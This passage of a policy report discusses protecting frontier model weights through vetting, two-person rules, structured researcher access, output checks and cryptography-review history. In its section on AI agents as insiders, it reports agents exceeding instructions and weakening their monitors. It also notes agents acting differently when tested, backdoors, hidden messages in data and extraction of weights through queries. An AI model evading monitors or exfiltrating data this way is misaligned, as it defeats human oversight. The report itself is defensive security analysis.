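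These checks can slow research considerably. Jefferson Lab (2025) told its staff that the vetting period for nationals of China, Russia and several other countries had risen from seven to 45 days, and that vetting must finish before they arrive.

Citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran may not enter the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories unless the department certifies to Congress that the visit serves national security. The underlying law, the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*, allows the department to admit citizens of these countries who are permanent US residents. The order's section on the ban omits this exception, so a manager who reads only the order could turn away someone the law allows in.

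The order has looser rules for formal international projects. If a country has joined one under a government agreement, its researchers don't need a separate access request to receive information that the project generates and the partners have agreed to share. They still go through the usual procedures to enter a site. A multinational institute could apply the same principle by specifying in its founding treaty what information each member country's researchers may see.

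### The dispute over nationality

People who favour restrictions argue that vetting examines a person's past and can't rule out later pressure from a government. A researcher with a clean record may receive a threat against their parents two years after being hired. In a letter of 23 June, the US senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee say that China's National Intelligence Law obliges every Chinese citizen, wherever they live, to cooperate with the country's intelligence services (Office of Senator Lee, 2026). They count about 2,100 Chinese nationals employed at the national laboratories in the 2025 fiscal year and another 1,300 on long research assignments. A bill reported by the Washington Free Beacon would restrict entry to all 17 laboratories for nationals of five countries.

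The risk of coercion is real, but the senators' figures show how many people could come under pressure, not how many have leaked anything. Nationality is also an imprecise guide to that risk. A ban on a country's nationals misses a naturalised citizen whose family still lives there, and it excludes a refugee who has good reason to hate its government.

Opponents of broad bans argue that the bans drive away talent and punish people for their origin. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) presents openness to foreign researchers as the main advantage of the American system. Much of the evidence that suspicion does harm comes from the China Initiative, a programme the US Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022 to stop Chinese economic espionage. Nearly 90% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage, and only a quarter of the charges led to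 convictions, according to MIT Technology Review figures cited by Fortune (2024). Many of the cases concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later, by which time his research group had dispersed.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities. It found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The sample was not random, and the paper warns that its biases probably exaggerate the harm. The 61% may also include many people who will never leave, and relatively few researchers had returned to China.

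Studies of what researchers did avoid some of these problems. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compared ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States with similar groups before and after 2016, when relations with China worsened. The ethnically Chinese researchers' output fell by 8–11%, and ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues) found a similar decline among life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China.

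Restrictions hurt China too. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, estimate that Chinese researchers with American co-authors lost 6% of their yearly citations after 2018. The loss per researcher was about as large as the one Jia and colleagues found among American life scientists, and China's scientific output kept growing. Both facts make it harder for a government that wants to slow a rival to count the loss as a success.

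These studies do not measure the effects of a narrow access rule. Flynn and colleagues blame a hostile atmosphere more than any formal policy, because they found that many of the effects began before the China Initiative and extended to Chinese Americans and to ethnically Chinese scientists from other countries. Denying a few people access to a weights file, with reasons and a right of appeal, might do much less damage. None of the studies estimated how many thefts the restrictions prevented.

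Whether a ban on people from a particular country is worthwhile depends largely on how much more likely they are to leak. Suppose that ten of the 150 people with access come from a country that pressures its citizens, and that each of them is five times as likely to leak as each of the others. Excluding those ten lowers the yearly chance of a leak from 17.3% to 13.1%. Cutting the list to twelve people instead lowers it to 5.8%, even if all twelve come from that country. If all twelve posed only the ordinary risk, the chance would be 1.2%, but a single person 50 times as likely to leak as each of the others would raise it to 6%. An institute should therefore shorten the list before it considers anyone's nationality, and then look closely at the individual ties of those who remain.

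### When clearances stop at the border

At an institute with twelve member countries, a researcher's clearance from one may not be recognized by the other eleven. Each government has its own clearance levels and grounds for disqualification, and may be unwilling to share its files. Many researchers have also lived in several countries, so no single government knows their whole history.

In NATO, each member vets its own citizens to common minimum standards, and the other members accept the results. A citizen's own government usually knows the most about them. However, the system is only as reliable as its least careful member, and a government that wants to place a spy in an institute would be vetting its own agent.

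The Select Agent Program offers a closer model for letting staff move between sites. A person approved at one laboratory can work at another without a new assessment, and keeps the same identification number. This works because the FBI does every check. The program does not solve the international problem, since foreign applicants must be in the United States with a valid visa before the FBI will assess them.

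The institute can avoid part of the problem by not holding any government's classified information. Its weights and software flaws then need protection but are not legally state secrets, so its treaty can create a separate approval valid only at the institute. The applicant fills in one form, and every member country where they have lived for more than six months in the past ten years searches its own records. Each country replies "no concern", or names a type of concern and provides enough evidence for the institute to question the applicant. The institute makes the decision, so no member can veto another's citizen by refusing to cooperate.

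A member may still say that its evidence is too secret to show the applicant. A small group of judges or retired officials from other members could then read the evidence and advise the institute. This is less fair than an open hearing, but better than acting on an accusation that nobody outside the accusing government has examined.

### Working with access and giving it up

Vetted staff can still make mistakes or change their minds. Under a two-person rule, nobody can copy the weights or change the limits on outgoing data without a second person's approval. If each member of a twelve-person team had an independent 0.1% chance of wanting to leak in a given year, the chance that any of the 66 possible pairs both wanted to would be about 0.007%. This estimate is far too low, because colluders recruit one another and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it.

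An international institute can strengthen the two-person rule by requiring the two people to be citizens of different countries. A government trying to get around the rule would then have to corrupt or deceive someone outside its jurisdiction, and no one loses their job because of their citizenship.

People with access should also have separate accounts for the open and protected tiers, with different passwords and machines. An attacker who takes over a researcher's open account with a phishing email then has no route from that account to the weights. Someone other than the account holder should decide what each account may do.

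Monitoring is easier when fewer people have access. If software wrongly flags 1% of people each day, a group of 150 generates about ten false alarms a week, while a group of twelve generates fewer than one, few enough for the security team to investigate each alarm properly. Juijn and colleagues also suggest honeypots, which are decoy systems that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so the security team should ask about almost any visit.

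When someone leaves a Select Agent laboratory or moves to other work, the laboratory must make sure they can no longer reach the agents, for example by retrieving keys, changing locks and disabling passwords and entry cards. It must also immediately tell the program that it has ended their access, and why. An AI institute should do the same within the hour, and cancel any programs still running under the person's account. It cannot recover what they remember, but a contract can forbid a former employee to disclose an unrepaired flaw. A long ban on working for competitors, however, would deter good applicants, and a court might not enforce it.

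### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on its own, may have an account, read files and start computing jobs much as an employee does. In 2026 a leading developer reported incidents in which its agents went beyond their instructions and in some cases weakened the systems that monitored them. An agent can also do damage without intending harm, for example by uploading a protected file to an outside service to finish a task quickly.

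No one can run a background check on an AI agent, but the institute can test it in ways that would be impractical with people, such as offering it a decoy weights file a thousand times under slightly different conditions. Good results are reassuring but not conclusive, because the agent may behave differently when it recognises a test or when an attacker hides instructions in a document it reads.

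The independence assumption does not hold for agents. A hundred agents running on the same model are likely to share its weaknesses, so an instruction that misleads one may mislead all of them. For the same reason, an agent should not count as the second person under a two-person rule, especially when it is checking a copy of itself.

Each AI agent needs a tier and its own account, with no more rights than the person who started it and usually far fewer. An agent that summarises test results can have permission to read one folder for two hours, but not to open the weights, send data out, change the monitoring or start other agents. Once an agent has read protected material, its notes and saved memory are protected too, and the institute should not reuse them in the open tier.

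If an agent's model runs on a company's servers, every file the agent reads goes to that company, so agents in the protected tier should use models that run on the institute's own machines. Open-weight models make this possible, although such a model could contain a backdoor that its developer or someone else planted.

### The invented institute's access list

At the invented institute, twelve people have direct access to the general model's weights, including the administrators who could grant it to themselves. No more than three of the twelve may come from any one country. The other 138 people in the programme use the model through an interface. In the cyber-defence programme, only the two or three people working on a flaw can open its description.

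The institute starts vetting when it offers someone a job and allows 45 days for the members' replies. Meanwhile the new employee works in the open tier. Approval lasts three years, with a short review every year and whenever the person's duties change.

Citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone, whether or not their country is a member. A close tie to a government that coerces people can count against an applicant for the twelve posts, but the institute has to identify the tie and explain why a smaller role would not reduce the risk enough. The applicant can appeal to a panel made up mostly of outsiders, but stays out of the protected tier until the panel decides.

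The institute registers 400 AI agents in its first year, each with a named employee who is responsible for it. When that employee leaves, the agent's account closes the same day.

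## Letting outside researchers study protected models without holding the weights

Most people who could learn something from a protected model will never have access to its weights. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) proposes a way to include them, in which the developer keeps the model and lets others interact with it under set conditions. For this to work, the developer has to restrict what people use the model for and stop them from getting around those limits by modifying or reconstructing the model.

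Scientists often need to modify a model or look inside it, so forbidding both rules out a lot of research. A developer can allow some of this research in several ways, from answering questions over the internet to inviting researchers into the building, but the methods that permit more research generally also expose more of the model.

### Queries, with and without safeguards

With ordinary query access, a researcher sends prompts and reads the answers. This is enough to measure how accurate a model is, whether it treats dialects differently, or how often it refuses dangerous requests. It does not show what happens inside the model, and a model can refuse a request that it is able to fulfill. The answers reveal little about the weights, although a competitor could train another model on the answers.

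Evaluators can learn more if the developer switches off the filters and provides a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. If that version fails to write attack code, the model probably lacks the ability. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that reading the model's written reasoning helps to distinguish a refusal from a real limit. The evaluators still can't see inside the model, but the main security risk is now its harmful answers, which a malicious evaluator could use to plan a cyberattack.

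Anthropic released one model as two products on 9 November, according to its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which does not have the same safeguards.

Fable has the same abilities as Mythos, so anyone who gets around Fable's safeguards gets much of what Mythos offers. Approval for Mythos changes what the model will answer but doesn't give researchers more access to its internals. A public institute that copied this arrangement would do better to approve individual projects than whole organisations, since one university may house both a virus laboratory and thousands of students.

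### Fine-tuning through an interface

A developer can also fine-tune a copy of the model on its own computers, using training examples that researchers upload, and let them query the result without receiving the altered copy. Researchers can then look for dormant abilities and test how easily someone who stole the weights could remove the model's safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for less than $200 of computing.

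Researchers who fine-tune a model through an interface cannot see which parts of the model changed. They also cannot train it towards an unusual goal unless the interface lets them define one. The altered copy may give harmful answers, and the training examples could be used to remove safeguards from other models. However, the developer can watch for misuse and delete the copy.

Auditors should say exactly what they were able to do with a model, because researchers define the usual access labels differently. Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning as "grey-box" access, meaning partial access to a model's internals, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies it as "white-box", or full, access.

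### Studying a model's internals from a distance

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service funded by the US National Science Foundation, lets scientists read and change the internal activity of large models on remote computers. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. A researcher writes code that specifies which internal values to read or change. A program called NNsight turns the code into a graph of operations, which the server inserts into the model's calculation. The server sends back only the values the researcher asked to save.

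In one example, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and sets three of its artificial neurons to a high value, which makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth". Other people can use the same model at the same time, because each researcher's changes affect only their own run.

Outside researchers can do most interpretability research on a protected model without holding its weights. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" when researchers can run any process on the model except copying its weights. This kind of access works poorly for experiments that need large amounts of raw internal data, at least if the institute limits how much data may leave.

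NDIF hosts only open-weight models, so its designers did not need to stop users from reconstructing the weights. With a protected model, reconstruction would be the main danger. One layer of a model multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, so if a researcher sets one input to 1 and the rest to 0, the output is one column of that table. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, 10,000 such experiments would reveal all 100 million weights.

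Blocking this experiment would not help much, because a researcher could use mixed inputs and solve for the weights afterwards. A limit on outgoing data is more reliable, because anyone reconstructing a trillion weights has to take out about as much data as the file contains, less any savings from compression. The limit must cover all outside users together, or ten colluding teams could extract the weights ten times as fast.

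Researchers who do their analysis on the server need to export less data. For example, they might train a probe, a simple classifier that checks for signs of a concept in the model's internal activity. A probe for a layer with 10,000 values takes up 20 kilobytes, a hundredth of the two megabytes needed for a full record of that activity for one token.

Remote access could also help researchers study models that need no protection. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on a general knowledge test. Much stronger models were free to download, but many laboratories probably lacked the hardware or engineers to run them.

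### Working on site

A researcher at a terminal inside the developer's building can change a program, look at the result and try again without sending each version for approval. They can also ask the developers why something failed. On-site access suits experiments that the remote interface's designers did not anticipate. It excludes people who cannot travel, and the building has room for only a few visitors at a time.

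Visitors may remember training methods and mention them to a competitor. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. They compare on-site audits to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. The comparison supports letting foreigners into sensitive sites, but model weights, unlike a reactor, can be carried out on a portable drive. A visiting AI researcher should therefore have a temporary account and a terminal that cannot export files.

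Researchers also need enough time to use their access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. In 2025, outside evaluators had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer testing with queries can make measurements more reliable, but it may still miss a backdoor that someone looking inside the model would find.

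### Whether queries are enough for an audit

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only query a model can find a fault but can hardly rule one out. For example, an auditor can ask questions to find cases where a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. If a probe cannot detect from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers.

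The number of queries matters too. If 10,000 randomly chosen requests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would fail about 300 times a day. The rate in actual use could be higher, because attackers don't choose their requests at random.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need, at minimum, to be able to query a model. Queries test the actual system, work regardless of its design, and expose less than stronger forms of access. Evidence from a model's internals can also be misleading, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for interpreting it are imperfect.

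The two positions are compatible because the access an audit needs depends on its purpose. Queries may be enough to check whether a public service treats users fairly. To judge whether a model would be dangerous if stolen, auditors need at least to be able to fine-tune it, because a thief could do the same.

The case for studying a model's internals is promising but less settled. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that white-box methods had proved most useful on open models, and that outside evaluators had not yet tried them on closed ones. They suggest giving evaluators query access for minor updates, fine-tuning access and some internal information for large improvements, and full access when a release decision depends on the evaluation. This order seems sensible, although evaluators may not know how large an improvement is until they have tested the model.

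### The Five Safes applied to weights

Statistical agencies have long let researchers analyse confidential records, such as tax returns, in secure research environments. Many use a framework called the Five Safes to set the conditions of access. *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the NAIRR Task Force's plan for the American research programme that includes NAIRR Secure, also recommends the framework. An institute can turn each part of it into a rule for model weights.

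| Safe | What a statistical agency asks | A rule for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Does the study have a proper purpose, and does it need confidential records? | The team names its question and the weakest form of access that would answer it |
| People | Will these researchers follow the rules? | Only named people may use the model, under an agreement that also binds their university |
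| Settings | Can anyone take the records away? | Researchers send programs to the weights, and the weights stay where they are |
| Data | Do the records identify anyone? | The team gets a smaller or earlier version of the model if that would do |
| Outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | Results pass an output check and count towards a limit on outgoing data |

The comparison is weakest for safe data. An agency can remove names and round incomes without spoiling most studies, but no one can anonymise a model's weights. Sharing a small part of the weights is unlikely to create much risk, according to Casper and colleagues, but it rarely lets anyone study the whole model. Safe settings and safe outputs therefore have to provide more of the protection.

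Fine-tuning a model may produce a more dangerous one, whereas analysing tax records leaves the records unchanged. The institute should therefore approve a researcher's procedure as well as the research question.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial in which outside researchers studied the recommendations of Dailymotion, a French video platform, without seeing the company's records. Dailymotion gave the researchers imitation data on which to develop their code, then reviewed the code and ran it on the real data. The researchers found that the recommendations did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos.

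However, Dailymotion could have refused the question, and so could the owner in every other trial of this system that Beers and Toner knew of. A public institute has less reason than a company to fear embarrassing results, but its model developers should still not decide which outsiders may examine their work.

### Enclaves that keep both sides' secrets

An outside tester may also have secrets to protect. If a government institute sends private test questions to a company's model, the company can read them, and they may end up in its training data even if nobody intends it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half of 31 models. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that many proposals for secure audits protect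 the model's owner but let the owner see the tests.

A joint enclave uses confidential computing to keep both the model and the tests inside protected hardware. Trask and colleagues describe the process:

1. One party starts the enclave. The only extra power this gives it is the ability to switch the enclave off.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Each party checks that this is the software they agreed on.
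3. If necessary, they exchange imitation versions of the model and the tests, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
4. Each party uploads its secret material and code over an encrypted connection.
5. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may hide sensitive parts, but the hidden parts can use only approved operations that cannot send data out.
6. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to one or both of them, as agreed.

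The UK's AISI tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenMined, the non-profit that develops the software. Instead of secret material, they used the old open-weight model GPT-2 and a few questions from a public biology dataset. The test took less than two hours to run. It showed that a government and a company could jointly approve an evaluation, but neither had anything to lose if the protection failed. Anthropic could also see AISI's evaluation code, though not its data.

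The 2026 trials involved real secrets. Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small private model, with its own prompts designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context. AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, tested the same model in another trial with unused prompts from a private safety benchmark. Trask and colleagues report that the system worked but do not give the model's scores.

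The protection was also incomplete. Google could not rewrite all of the model's code to use only open operations, so AVERI had to accept some code it could not check. Google's services both signed and verified the evidence about what the enclave was running. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chipmaker conspire, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. A tester who distrusts a model's owner would want a different company to run the enclave and verify the software.

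The trial with AVERI's prompts used one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that a running model needs 20% more memory than its weights alone, so a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per weight would need about 15 such chips. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the system to clusters of chips. They expect legal agreements and code review to take more effort than the extra computing, which they estimate at less than 5%.

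### Deciding access by purpose and risk

Toh and Jain propose that public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide who may use which AI systems. Their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model has three tiers. "AI for Learning" covers limited systems that anyone may use anonymously or download. "AI for Exploration" gives researchers and businesses more capable systems and asks them to register. "Full-Scale Frontier AI" is available only to vetted organisations, with full records of use and no public weights.

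An assessor scores each system on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and a combined measure of intended use and demonstrated safety. The system goes into the highest tier that any of the four scores indicates. A model with modest capability that can spend money and start other agents by itself could therefore be placed in the top tier.

Taking the highest score prevents a good result on one measure from hiding a bad one on another, but it causes more false alarms. If each of four measures had an independent 10% chance of overrating a harmless system, 34% of harmless systems would end up in too high a tier. The proposal also puts anything offered for research in at least the middle tier, where users must normally identify themselves. That seems unnecessary when a student wants to study the internals of a tiny model.

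Toh and Jain present no trial of the scheme. They also give few numerical thresholds, so two assessors could easily disagree. They acknowledge that restricting the strongest systems concentrates power in fewer hands, and in response they propose a broad middle tier and structured access for auditors at both restricted levels. A public institute could help by providing that access itself, since even vetted researchers need a host willing to let them study a model.

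### One set of weights with a secret key

Releasing weights normally gives everyone the same model. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, try to avoid this with Tiered Language Models. Anyone can download and run such a model, but someone with a secret key can rearrange about 5% of its weights to unlock further abilities. The key lists which parts to swap, such as individual neurons in different layers.

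To give a model a key, developers have to train both arrangements of its weights together on public data, because rearranging a finished model's weights would destroy what it has learned. The swappable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, so the public one has to rely on the other 95%. The developers then train only the swappable weights on private data, with a penalty for any change in the public model's behaviour.

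El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. In the larger model, the keyed version learned Spanish, while the public version did not improve at it. The keyed version also learned to follow instructions. Its win rate in an automated comparison rose from about 50% to more than 85%, while the public version's fell to about 15%. In the smaller model, the keyed version memorised all 400 invented facts about fictional people, and the public version recalled none. Another small model had three keys, which unlocked German, Turkish and Spanish in turn.

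Training the keyed arrangement at every twentieth step added only about 5% to the computation. In a separate comparison, the public version needed about 6% more training steps to match an ordinary model.

The researchers then tried to extract the facts without the key. They fine-tuned the public version on half of the fictional biographies and tested it on the other half. Even after 100 passes through the training material, it recalled none of the hidden facts. In earlier models that kept abilities behind a password in the prompt, a few demonstrations had unlocked them. Recall also stayed near zero until the attacker knew more than 90% of the key.

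This is good evidence that fine-tuning does not easily recover hidden facts, but much weaker evidence that it does not recover hidden abilities. Learning one invented person's salary does not help a model work out another's, whereas fine-tuning it on examples of attack code may teach it to write new attacks. An attacker would not need to unlock the protected ability if the public version could learn it through fine-tuning. The researchers did not test whether having the keyed abilities in the weights makes them easier for the public version to learn.

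They acknowledge that their models are tiny, that they tried only a few attacks and that they have no proof of security. The swappable weights also leave a statistical trace that helps an attacker find them, but not work out their correct arrangement.

The key would also be easy to steal. El Feghali and colleagues calculate that a key for a 200-billion-parameter model would take up only about half a megabyte. A file that small is easy to distribute, but a limit on outgoing data would not protect it, just as it would not protect the description of a software flaw. If the key leaked, the developer could not make copies that people had already downloaded require a new one. For now, the method seems better suited to licensed data than to dangerous abilities.

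### What a university team gets at the invented institute

Suppose four researchers at a university in a member country want to know whether the institute's trillion-parameter model processes a request differently when it recognises a safety test. With query access, they could see whether its answers change, but not whether its internal activity does. They ask for remote access to the model's internals and explain why they could not answer the question by studying an open-weight model.

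The weights would be of little use to the team even if the institute let it hold them. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that fully fine-tuning the 405-billion-parameter Llama model takes 3.25 terabytes of memory. At the same rate, a trillion-parameter model would need about eight terabytes. That would take 100 high-end chips, which would cost $2.5 million, not counting servers.

A panel of two of the institute's interpretability scientists and one outsider decides on the request within ten working days. The model's developers can warn the panel of a security problem but have no vote. The four researchers prove their identity, and the university signs the agreement. The researchers don't need the 45-day vetting for the protected tier, because only their programs enter it.

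The team first tests its programs on an open-weight model and then on one of the small versions the institute trained before the large model. Institute staff review each program before running it on the large model. The interface allows only listed operations and records every run.

The institute lets 200 megabytes leave the protected tier each day and reserves 50 of them for outside users. With ten outside teams, each gets five megabytes a day. Probes for all 100 of the model's layers take up two megabytes in total, so they fit within that allowance, but the raw activity for three tokens does not. If all ten teams saved their full allowance for 60 days and pooled it, they would have three gigabytes. Under the most extreme compression estimate, a usable copy of the model would still take up 20 gigabytes.

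The team must make a separate request to test whether fine-tuning removes the difference. The fine-tuned copy stays in the protected tier, and staff delete it when the project ends. For work that the interface cannot handle, one member of the team can spend 20 working days on site after passing the full vetting. The visitor works at a terminal without access to the weights file, so the number of people with direct access stays at twelve.

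The team may also have private test questions that it doesn't want the model's developers to see. The institute offers a joint enclave for these, run by an outside cloud provider. At first, the enclave is available only for a small version of the model that fits on one chip.

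## Releasing results and moving work back into the open

A researcher in the protected tier may want to export a table of test scores, publish a paper, release a model, or move a whole project into the open tier. The institute can't undo any of these. But governments fund it to share what it learns, so it needs reviewers who can approve harmless releases quickly and recognise the few that should wait.

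### Output checks

When researchers analyse confidential records in a secure research environment, the statistical agency's staff check each result before it leaves, because a reader could use it to work out something about one person or company. Guidelines that European statistical offices drew up in 2010 give reviewers rules of thumb. Each cell in a table should cover at least ten people or firms, and no single firm should account for more than half of a cell's total. Reviewers can make an exception if the researcher shows that a result is harmless.

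Two results that are each safe to release can reveal private information when combined. Suppose a researcher publishes the average income of 50 villagers, €30,000, and later that of 49 of them, €29,000. Anyone can calculate the two totals and subtract one from the other to find that the omitted villager earns €79,000. Reviewers therefore need a record of what they have already released.

Most tables of a model's test scores are harmless, but a table that counts unrepaired software flaws by product would show attackers where to look. Extra digits are a less obvious risk, because an insider could hide a message in them. If a table has 1,000 numbers with 12 unnecessary digits each, those digits can hold about five kilobytes, enough to describe a software flaw. Rounding the numbers removes these digits without losing anything the reader needs.

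Reviewers check code for passwords, test answers left in comments, protected training settings, and long lists of numbers that might be model weights. When they review a paper, they also have to read the appendices and example prompts, and consider whether someone could learn how to carry out an attack from the paper and the team's earlier ones together.

Activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, are much harder to check than tables. A reviewer can see that a cell in a table covers only three people, but a harmless list of 10,000 activations looks like a harmful one. Researchers have reconstructed short texts almost word for word from such numbers, so activations recorded on a private document may reveal its contents. Enough activations would also reveal the model's weights, which is one reason to limit how much data leaves the institute. Releasing only averages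 over many texts is safer still, when averages are enough for the purpose.

A fine-tuned model may have memorised some of its training examples or learned a dangerous skill from them, and nobody can tell by reading its weights. An institute should therefore assign it a tier, as it would any new model, rather than send it through the output check. This applies even to a small file of changes to an open-weight model, because anyone can apply the changes to their own copy.

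Output checks also need enough staff. Suppose researchers at the hypothetical institute submit 40 requests a week, and each of its two reviewers clears 12. The backlog grows by 16 a week, so after ten weeks 160 requests are waiting, and a new one will take nearly seven weeks to reach a reviewer. Researchers may then combine their results into larger requests, which take longer to check, or avoid the protected tier altogether.

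Two more reviewers would raise the capacity to 48 requests a week. Alternatively, software could release the simplest outputs, such as rounded scores on a public test. It would have to handle at least 16 of the 40 weekly requests to stop the queue from growing. If it handled 20 and two of those were rechecked as a sample, the reviewers would have 22 requests a week and time for 24. At that rate they would need 80 weeks to clear the existing backlog, so the institute should also borrow a third reviewer for about three months.

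### The voluntary review of cryptography papers

Until the 1970s, advanced cryptography, the science of codes, belonged largely to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. University researchers then invented public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the recipient can decrypt it. The NSA feared that academic papers would help foreign governments improve their codes and would expose weaknesses in American ones. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, adds that some American code equipment dated from soon after the Second World War and that new theory could shorten its useful life.

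The first attempts to control cryptography research were clumsy. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned an engineering society that a conference on cryptography might violate arms export law. The conference went ahead, although professors presented some of their students' papers to make sure the universities would provide legal support. The Patent Office then ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order came with no reason, end date or route of appeal. The government withdrew it in June 1978, after protests.

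Export law was also a weak basis for stopping publication. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) cites a 1978 memorandum in which Justice Department lawyers concluded that using the export rules this way against private researchers was unconstitutional. The memorandum was not binding, and in August 1982 officials got more than 100 unclassified papers removed from an optical engineering symposium by threatening to apply the same rules.

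In 1980 the National Security Agency objected to two grant proposals, from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who had helped invent RSA encryption. The National Science Foundation funded Adleman anyway, but he had to report any result that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing it.

At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up a Public Cryptography Study Group of nine people, including the agency's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. None of its members had sought a security clearance for the work. The group proposed a voluntary system instead. Denning's *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (July 1981) described the proposal to computer scientists.

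Under the proposal, authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody would have to take part or accept the result. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that reviewers would struggle to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could lead to a compulsory one.

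By the time Wallerstein wrote, the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme and found problems with only two, which it resolved with the authors. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through. It also disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals, since referees might see a dangerous result before the agency did.

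Pierce considers the scheme a failure and quotes a judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) is more favourable, reporting that the review was still in operation, with few requests for changes and apparently no lasting harm to research. Forty-six papers is a fair number for a field that published fewer than 100 a year, so researchers cannot all have ignored the scheme. But MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA routinely, and the researchers most likely to cause trouble could choose not to take part.

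Pierce also describes earlier voluntary systems. American censorship during the First World War largely failed because sensitive information appeared in publications that had not joined. During the Second World War, the US Office of Censorship issued a code that worked better because it was narrow and named the kinds of military information that would help an enemy.

An AI institute has an advantage over the NSA because it can require review in its employment contracts. But the NSA's job was easier because cryptography was a small field. Wallerstein points out that it had only a few dozen researchers, a reviewing agency that understood their work, and very few papers that caused problems. An institute can reproduce these conditions for its own protected tier, but hardly for AI research in general.

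### Secrecy that helped and secrecy that hurt

The NSA sometimes used a secret discovery to protect the public. In the 1970s, IBM designed an encryption method that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard. According to the National Research Council, some of the changes the NSA suggested appear to have strengthened it against differential cryptanalysis, an attack not widely known at the time. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2014) notes that a paper first showed in the early 1990s that the designers had prepared for attacks IBM and the NSA knew of in 1975.

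An institute can sometimes release a defence and withhold the attack it protects against, as IBM and the NSA did with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), but outsiders then have to take the defence on trust. DES used a shorter key than IBM's original design, and many people suspected that the NSA had made the standard weak enough to break. The suspicion lasted for years, even though the rest of the design was strong. In 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a DES key by trying possible keys one after another.

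During the 1990s the US government used export controls to slow the spread of strong encryption. The controls applied only to products for foreign customers, but many companies left strong encryption out of their domestic products too, because they disliked selling a weak version abroad and a strong one at home. A 1992 agreement made it easier to export products with 40-bit keys, which a personal computer could break in about a month. The government largely gave up these controls in 2000. They had left ordinary Americans less secure as well as foreigners, so before an institute restricts a method that can be used for both attack and defence, it should ask who else depends on it.

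### The dispute of December 2026

In 2026, AI companies testing their own models made the kind of breakthrough the NSA had once feared. In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The statement does not name any algorithms. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and have restricted access to the findings.

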